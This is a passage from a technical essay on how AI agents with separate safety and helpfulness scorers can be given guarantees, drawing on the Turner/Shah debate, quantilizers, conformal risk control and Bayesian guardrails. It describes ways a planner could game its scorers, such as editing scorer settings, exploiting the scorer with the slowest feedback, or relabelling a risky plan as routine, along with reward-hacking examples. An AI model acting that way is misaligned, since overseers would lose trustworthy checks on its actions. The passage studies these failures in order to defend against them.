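That narrows the claim considerably, but Shah still could not tell which agents it covered. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes at a time, and keeps a change if it raises the score for predicted diamonds. Shah asked why this didn't count as optimising the grader. Turner answered that training also affects which changes the agent generates. An agent rewarded for diamonds will tend to propose ways to make diamonds, while one rewarded for high grades will tend to propose studying the grader. But he admitted that he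 was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction.

### How the dispute bears on separate scorers

The server agent works much like Turner's sample program but has three scorers. Whether his objection applies depends on details that a diagram of the planner and scorers would not show.

**The number of plans.** Turner says he usually considers at most three plans. Shah replies that a short list is not safe in itself, because something had to select the plans on it. If the server planner writes thousands of drafts and submits the four with the highest predicted scores, those four are still the results of a wide search. The number of possible drafts grows quickly with the number of steps, since ten options at each of twenty steps give $10^{20}$ sequences. By contrast, Hydra-MDP scores a fixed list of paths that nobody designed to fool its scoring heads.

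**Whether the planner models its scorers.** Let $W(p)$ be the outcome that the world model predicts for plan $p$, and let $W_S(p)$ be the score that it predicts the safety scorer will report once the plan is complete. The agent can rank plans by either of these:

$$S\big(W(p)\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad W_S(p)$$

An agent can rate a plan by applying its present scorer $S$ to the predicted outcome, or by predicting the score that the scorer will give later. Suppose a plan includes editing the scorer's settings so that it always returns 1. The second rule gives that plan a perfect score, but under the first, the present scorer can recognise the edit as unsafe and reject the plan. Shah recommends the first rule for this reason. It removes the incentive to tamper with the scorer, but it doesn't answer Turner's objection. The child in Turner's example, evaluation-child, already rates plans with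 his present model of his mother, and he can still search for plans that mislead that model.

Developers can also unintentionally teach a planner about its scorers. Gao's home robot revises its plans to improve the weakest rating, so the planner learns which criterion to address. This is useful if the planner improves the plan itself, but it could raise the rating by changing only the description. Training the planner on accepted plans creates a similar incentive, since it learns what avoids each veto.

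Turner's own theory allows for this kind of conflict inside one agent. In his example, a desire for luxury goods produces a plan to buy a golden laptop and emphasizes how the purchase will help the economy, so that the plan also appeals to the person's altruism. A server planner that mainly pursues helpfulness could similarly describe Plan A as routine maintenance to get it a better safety score. Separate criteria don't prevent this and may even show the planner which objection it has to overcome.

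**Whether the scorers keep learning.** Byrnes's objection suggests that scorers should develop along with the planner, and developers can retrain separate scorers one at a time. But the scorers will learn at different speeds, because the helpfulness scorer gets a new measurement whenever the agent frees space, while evidence of lost data may take months to reach the safety scorer. As the planner improves, the scorer with the slowest feedback is likely to become the easiest to fool. Shah's condition that the agent must not be able to exploit its grader would therefore have to hold for every scorer whose mistake could change the decision.

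Developers could instead use the scorers only in training, to produce an agent that avoids destroying people's files and needs no scores when it acts. Turner accepts this use. Such an agent would have no reason to study the safety scorer. But if the scorer overlooked the audit during training, the agent could learn that deleting last year's files is fine, which is Shah's worry. Developers would also no longer be able to inspect the scores before each decision. They could keep one scorer out of training and use it as a check, since the agent would not have been trained to satisfy it.

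### Do trained agents think about their graders?

In 2022, Turner and Shah expected that ordinary training would mostly produce agents with direct goals. Agents can still pay attention to how they are graded. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in one evaluation showed a strong interest in how it was scored.

Such an interest doesn't prove that high scores are an agent's main goal, because an agent that wants to complete a task can also benefit from knowing what counts as completion. But developers can't assume that a capable planner will ignore its scorers, so the design is closer to the one Turner warns about.

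An agent can also exploit a grader without thinking about the grader. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on a weak judge's verdicts, better judges rejected a growing share of the credit it gained. Training can produce this just by reinforcing answers the judge overrates, so we can't tell from the answers alone whether the model had any concept of the judge.

Foster uses the video game CoinRun to show how to tell such motives apart. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, an agent that aims for the coin behaves the same as one that aims for the right-hand end, until someone moves the coin. Developers could test the server agent in a similar way by announcing that the safety scorer no longer checks for backups and seeing whether the agent still makes them. An agent that values the files should keep making backups, while one that aims at the score has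 no reason to.

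## What can be guaranteed about an agent with separate scorers?

Testing an agent's motives covers only the situations that developers try, but they can also prove some things about untested plans. Suppose the server agent's code runs a plan only if the plan's safety score is at least 0.7. Anyone who reads the code can be sure that no plan with a lower score will run, however hard the planner searches, as long as the agent can't change the code or the score.

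That guarantee is only about scores, but the people who own the files want a guarantee that the agent never runs an unsafe plan. To infer that from the scores, developers have to assume something about how wrong the scorers can be.

### A margin for error

Let $S_i(p)$ be plan $p$'s score on criterion $i$, $V_i(p)$ its true level, and $f_i$ the lowest acceptable level. Suppose the scorer never overestimates any plan the planner considers by more than $e_i$. If the agent raises its floor from $f_i$ to $f_i + e_i$, every plan that passes satisfies

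$$V_i(p) \;\ge\; S_i(p) - e_i \;\ge\; (f_i + e_i) - e_i \;=\; f_i.$$

On the server, a required safety level of 0.7 and a maximum error of 0.1 give a floor of 0.8. Plans B and C still pass, but Plan D, at 0.72, no longer does. If the error can reach 0.3, the floor rises to 1 and the agent has to ask a person what to do.

With separate scorers, each criterion gets its own margin, and all the inequalities hold at the same time even if the errors are related. Requiring only a minimum total gives a much weaker guarantee. If the three scores must add up to at least 2.1, a plan can pass with a safety level of 0.1, because the other two criteria can contribute 2 points. Neither rule guarantees anything about a criterion that no scorer covers.

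The margin has to hold for every plan the planner considers, but tests usually measure a scorer's average error on a sample.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Suppose one harmful plan accounts for one in 10,000 plans in the test data. The scorer gives it 1 instead of 0 and scores every other plan correctly. Its average error is only 0.0001, but a planner that searches all the plans for the highest score will pick the harmful one every time if no other plan deserves a 1.

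Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measured regret, or how much worse an agent does than the best possible agent. If the training data covers every situation and action, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed average error, some realistic sets of training data still allow high regret. They also showed that the problem can persist when training penalises the agent for moving away from a familiar policy.

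The reason is easiest to see for single plans. If the average error is $\varepsilon$ and plan $p$ makes up a share $D(p)$ of the data, all that follows about that plan is

$$|S(p) - V(p)| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{D(p)}.$$

With $10^{20}$ possible plans, some must have a share of the data of $10^{-20}$ or less, so the limit on their error is useless. Collecting different data doesn't solve this, because if there are more than $1/\varepsilon$ bad plans, at least one must have a share below $\varepsilon$. The scorer can overrate that plan completely and still keep its average error within $\varepsilon$.

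This result describes a worst case. A scorer with a low average error can lead to a terrible choice, but it may not. In most of Zhang and Li's tests, wider searches still found better plans. The result also applies to separate scorers, because three scorers can each have a tiny average error and all overrate the same rare plan.

### Adding up error rates

Developers might know how often each scorer is wrong about the chosen plan, even if they don't know how large its errors can be. If scorer $i$ is wrong with probability $r_i$, then

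$$P(\text{at least one scorer is wrong}) \;\le\; r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_k.$$

The sum of the scorers' error rates is never lower than the share of plans that at least one scorer misjudges, but it can be higher because it counts a plan twice if two scorers are wrong about it. With error rates of 1, 2 and 3 per cent, the limit is 6 per cent. The true share would be 5.9 per cent if the errors were independent and 3 per cent if they overlapped as much as possible. Shared errors are dangerous when several scorers check the same criterion, but when the scorers check different criteria and all of them have to be right, shared errors mean fewer misjudged plans, given the same error rates.

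Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply this bound to language-model agents. They argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms. The robot can check the plan against the request and the house rules before it moves. It has to observe the building to learn that one room is closed for a clinical procedure, and it can learn that a resident has stepped into the corridor only once it is on its way. This is a good argument for separate scorers, but it is about timing and would apply even with a single criterion.

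If the three checks succeed with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the bound implies that all three succeed at least 94 per cent of the time. Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter formula, which adds back the chance of each pair of checks failing together but can overstate safety. Suppose all three checks fail together in 3 per cent of runs and never fail otherwise. The formula gives a 100 per cent chance that all three succeed, but the true figure is 97 per cent. Adding back only two of the three pairs would give a valid lower bound.

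They have not shown how to measure the probabilities reliably. Each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier steps, so statistics that assume independent samples don't apply. Developers would also have to repeat all the measurements after replacing the language model.

### The chosen plan is not a random plan

Most published error rates come from ordinary test items, whereas a planner tends to select plans that a scorer overrates. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in choosing among whole policies. If developers estimate the risk of each policy and deploy the most ambitious one that looks safe, they tend to pick one whose risk they underestimated.

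A simple correction exists if the candidates come from the same source as the test plans. Let $\eta$ be the chance that a random candidate is unsafe and passes anyway. The agent can run an unsafe plan only if at least one of its $N$ candidates is of this kind, so

$$P(\text{the chosen plan is unsafe}) \;\le\; N\eta.$$

With $\eta = 0.001$, the limit is 0.4 per cent for 4 candidates and 10 per cent for 100. For 10,000 candidates it is 1,000 per cent, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100 per cent. To keep the limit at 1 per cent with 10,000 candidates, $\eta$ has to be at most one in a million. Developers would need to test about three million plans without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of that. With several criteria, the scorers' failure rates have to add up to at most one in a million, so each scorer needs an even lower rate.

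How much the error margin has to grow with $N$ depends on the distribution of errors. Suppose developers accept a 1 per cent chance that any candidate's overestimate exceeds the margin. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, a sufficient margin is

$$e = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(N/0.01)},$$

which is $3.5\sigma$ for 4 candidates and $5.3\sigma$ for 10,000. For the heavy-tailed errors described earlier, where the chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^2$, the margin is 20 for 4 candidates and 1,000 for 10,000.

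$N$ has to include every draft that the planner scored and threw away. Even then, the correction fails for planners such as SafeDreamer, which generate each round of candidates from the previous round's best, because the later candidates no longer come from the source that developers tested.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the search itself. The agent starts from a trusted distribution $D$ of plans, such as clean-ups that careful administrators have carried out. It ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ (the best tenth if $q = 0.1$).

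No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. For any harm $c(p)$ that is never negative, even one that nobody has thought of, the expected harm therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c].$$

If colleagues lose an average of six minutes of work to the administrators' clean-ups, they will lose at most an hour on average to the quantilizer's. The same argument limits the problem that Fluri and colleagues found. If a scorer has an average error of 0.0001 on the trusted plans, its expected error on the quantilizer's choice is at most 0.001.

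Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee under these assumptions. He also shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how much good the score can overlook. Suppose half the administrators' clean-ups do serious hidden damage and the other half bring equally large hidden benefits, so the average hidden effect is zero. A quantilizer might pick only from the damaging half. Without a limit on hidden benefits or hidden harms, only imitating the administrators keeps a guarantee.

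Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a misleading score. In one, an agent had to hop forward but earned points for leaning forward. An agent trained to maximise the points leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximising agents on all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but the results were somewhat worse than imitation's on the other two. The guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game.

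Finding a trusted distribution may be the hardest part. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises this problem and several others. Lowering $q$ may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails, and an agent that builds a successor has no particular reason to make it a quantilizer. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a similar bound for an agent that picks at random among states with high observed rewards. The bound is meaningless if there could be as many states with false readings as states with high ones.

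Repeated decisions can also weaken the guarantee. If harms add up over ten decisions, the factor stays at $1/q$. But if the harm comes from the decisions combined, such as deleting all ten copies of a file one at a time, the factor can reach $(1/q)^{10}$, or ten billion for $q = 0.1$. Ranking complete plans avoids this growth, but developers then need a trusted distribution of complete plans.

Separate scorers can make the bound worse. If the agent picks at random from the plans that are in the top tenth on each of three unrelated criteria, only one trusted plan in a thousand qualifies, and the factor in the bound rises from 10 to 1,000. The factor stays at 10 if the agent instead picks from the top tenth of plans ranked by one combined score.

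### Setting a floor from past decisions

Conformal risk control uses past cases to choose a threshold. Suppose developers have records of $n$ requests to the server agent. For each request, $L_j(\lambda)$ is the harm that would have resulted with a safety floor of $\lambda$, and it can't exceed $B$. They choose the lowest floor for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \;\le\; \alpha.$$

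The extra $B$ is the harm the next request would cause in the worst case. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that, with the floor chosen this way, the expected harm on the next request is at most $\alpha$. For example, if harm is either 0 or 1, $\alpha$ is 0.05, and there are 199 past requests, the chosen floor can allow harm in at most nine of them.

This method can account for selection without multiplying by $N$. Each record covers an entire decision, including the planner's search, so the data already include the harm from picking overrated plans.

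But the proof requires that a higher floor never increases the harm. An agent that picks the most helpful plan above the floor can violate this, because a higher floor may rule out a harmless plan and leave a harmful one that still passes. Developers can restore the condition by counting a request as a failure whenever any harmful candidate passes the floor, even if the agent wouldn't have picked it, but then they have to find out what every candidate would have done.

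Prinster and colleagues remove the condition in another way. Their method starts at the strictest threshold, relaxes it step by step, and stops before the estimated risk first exceeds the limit. This slightly weakens the guarantee, by an amount that depends on how sharply the harm changes with the threshold and how much the chosen threshold depends on any single record. They tested the method on an existing dataset of individual claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's medical answers, using a confidence score to filter the claims. The method kept the share of false claims at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

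**Comparable data.** The past requests and the next one have to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real data may violate this. On the server, a stronger planner would violate exchangeability, as would one that has learned what the safety scorer overlooks.

The guarantee is also an average over both the past data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so an unlucky set of records can produce a floor that is too low. An average risk of 5 per cent could also mean no risk on nine-tenths of requests and a 50 per cent risk on the remaining tenth, which might be the requests that involve medical records.

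*MultiRisk* (2025) extends the method to several risks, each with its own score and threshold. This suits separate scorers, since developers can set a looser limit on wasted disk space than on lost data. The extended method still needs exchangeable data, and some combination of thresholds has to satisfy all the limits at once.

**Controlling the policy.** Prinster and colleagues' main method combines conformal calibration with a cap much like the quantilizer's. It starts from a policy $\pi_0$ whose risk is already acceptable and an improved policy $\pi_t$ that nobody has tested. The agent uses a mixture

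$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi_t(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the situation and $a$ the action. A small $\beta$ keeps the agent close to the safe policy and a large one lets it follow the new policy. Records from earlier policies, reweighted to represent the new one, determine how large $\beta$ can be. The expected harm is then at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

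where $\epsilon$ measures how much $\beta$ would change if one record were different. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the limit is 0.069.

In a test that imitates protein design, an agent without this control soon proposed infeasible sequences more than 80 per cent of the time. The controlled agent stayed near its limits, and with limits above 60 per cent it found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. A limit that high is acceptable when a failure only wastes a laboratory test. The theorem also assumes exact weights for the old records, but these require too much computation, so the experiments used estimates.

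### Limits on learned costs

SafeDreamer and the language model from Dai and colleagues both maximise reward while keeping expected costs below a limit, a set-up called a constrained decision process. A solution would satisfy every limit on average if the costs and the world were known exactly, but with learned models of both, it satisfies the limits only according to those models.

Simple arithmetic shows how the errors accumulate. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, the cost model is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in any state, and the world model's probability for any next event is off by at most $\delta$. By step $t$, the predicted probabilities can be off by $t\delta$, so over $H$ steps

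$$J^C_{\text{real}} \;\le\; J^C_{\text{predicted}} + H\varepsilon + \frac{H(H+1)}{2}\,\delta.$$

For SafeDreamer's 15 steps, with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a plan with a predicted cost of zero could have an expected cost of 1.5. The bound grows with the square of $H$, so it quickly becomes useless for longer plans. It also holds only if the errors stay within these limits on every plan the planner considers, which brings back the problem of the error margin.

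A limit on average harm per run permits rare disasters. An agent that causes 200 units of harm in one run out of a hundred, and none in the others, averages only 2. Scoring harms separately at least allows a strict limit on lost data and a looser one on downtime.

### Bayesian bounds on harm

An agent can consider many theories of how the world works, rather than trusting one world model, and act cautiously given all the theories that remain plausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study when this gives a guarantee. Each theory starts with a prior weight, and the agent raises the weights of theories that predict the data well.

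The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps a theory if it has at least a share $\alpha$ of the running total up to and including itself. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts. Here are some invented theories about the server:

| Theory | Weight | Share of running total | Chance that Plan A does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the old files | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
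| People rarely use them | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| An audit needs them | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| A court case needs them | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The weighted average is about 0.06, so a guardrail that allows a 10 per cent risk would approve Plan A. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the cautious guardrail keeps the first three theories, estimates the risk at 0.40, and blocks the plan.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guardrail never underestimates the true risk. The guarantee covers all times and all plans together, so a planner can compare a million plans without weakening it. Developers can also add criteria without the error rates adding up, because the guarantee depends only on whether the true theory is among those kept. The true theory must have some prior weight, however, and higher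 confidence requires a smaller $\alpha$, which makes the guardrail more cautious. If the true theory started with a weight of 0.1, 95 per cent confidence would require an $\alpha$ below 0.005. The guardrail would then keep the court case too and put the risk at 0.90.

Their experiment shows the same trade-off. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and the episode ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 theories with equal prior weights, so 95 per cent confidence would require an $\alpha$ below 0.00005. The guardrail rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to zero, and explosions were frequent when it was close to 1. Values in between did about as well as averaging the theories, and sometimes worse.

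The data may also fail to distinguish harm from recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, the theory that a score tracks lost files and the theory that it tracks reported losses make identical predictions. A cautious guardrail can keep both theories and still prevent tampering with the records, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harmful. Bengio and colleagues leave other problems open, including how to compute the weights for realistic theories and how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in a learned estimate of risk.

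### Scientist AI

Bengio's proposal for such an estimator is Scientist AI, which he and others introduced in 2025. The system predicts what will happen but has no goals of its own, and it could serve as a guardrail for other agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for its safety.

The system learns to treat most text as evidence that someone made a claim, without treating the claim as true. Training rewards it only for explaining a fixed set of data, never for what happens after someone uses its predictions. The guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm from an action with the odds from giving no answer, and blocks the action if the difference is too large.

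According to the theorem, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A predictor could cause the kind of harm the theorem covers only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The argument relies on the assumptions that such predictors are rare among those training could produce and that nothing in the training favours them.

This guarantee addresses the worry that a scorer might develop its own aims. It helps much less against a planner that searches for the scorer's mistakes, since the planner may need only one plan whose risk the scorer underestimates. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit behind the work, says that the argument doesn't by itself cover honest mistakes, misuse or larger agents built on the predictor. The guarantee also depends on what the training data supports. If nothing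 in the data suggests an audit, an honest predictor will still approve Plan A.

Bengio and colleagues' training condition rules out feedback in which a predictor's deployed answers affect its later training. Retraining a scorer on bad plans that it approved could violate this condition, so they would need a way to learn from these failures without creating that feedback.

They specify what converting text into claims must achieve but give no finished algorithm for doing it. LawZero says on its research page that it expects the system to provide guardrails for agents. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate goal is a tool that companies could attach to existing models.

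### Proofs about a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a broader family of designs with three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable behaviour, and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. LeCun's claim that his agents would be safe by design needs the same qualification, that safety is relative to the world model.

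A developer could write an exact model of the server's file system and prove that a plan never deletes a file without a backup. The proof would cover every sequence of commands in the model, including those never tested. But proving that nobody will miss a file requires a model of the people who use the server. The framework calls for a world model that includes every future effect relevant to the specification and is conservative where possible.

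Separate specifications fit this approach well. If a verifier proves that a plan preserves backups and also proves that it exposes no passwords, both results hold, and developers can check a third property without repeating the first two proofs. All the proofs still depend on the same world model.

Learned world models make such proofs harder. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model and build a simpler symbolic model for the verifier to analyse. It cites earlier work where researchers could measure the error this simplification introduces, but presents the complete system as a vision. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions don't establish safety. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, evaluation, execution or later updates.

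### The guarantees compared

| Guarantee | Main assumption | Effect of separating the scorers |
|---|---|---|
| No plan runs with a score below its floor | The agent can't change the code or the scores | No difference |
| No plan runs with a true level below its floor | No overestimate exceeds the margin on any plan considered | Helps, because each criterion has its own margin |
| The chance of any scoring error is at most the sum of the error rates | The rates apply to chosen plans | Helps find weak scorers, but each one adds to the sum |
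| The chance of running an unsafe plan is at most $N\eta$ | Candidates come from the same source as the test plans | Hurts, because each scorer needs a lower failure rate |
| Low average error ensures low regret | The data covers every plan, and the error is small even for the rarest | No difference |
| A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the trusted average | Trusted plans do little harm on average, and hidden benefits are limited | Hurts if plans must rank highly on every criterion, otherwise no difference |
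| Conformal methods keep average harm below a limit | Past and future decisions are comparable | Helps, because each risk can have its own limit |
| A constrained agent keeps expected costs below their limits | Cost and world-model errors are small on every plan considered | Helps, because each harm can have its own limit |
| A Bayesian guardrail never underestimates harm, with high probability | The true theory has enough prior weight, and the agent computes the weights correctly | No difference to the confidence level |
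| Training rarely produces a dangerous Scientist AI predictor | Dangerous predictors are rare, and training doesn't favour them | No difference |
| A verified plan meets its specification | The world model includes every relevant effect | Helps, because developers can prove each property separately |
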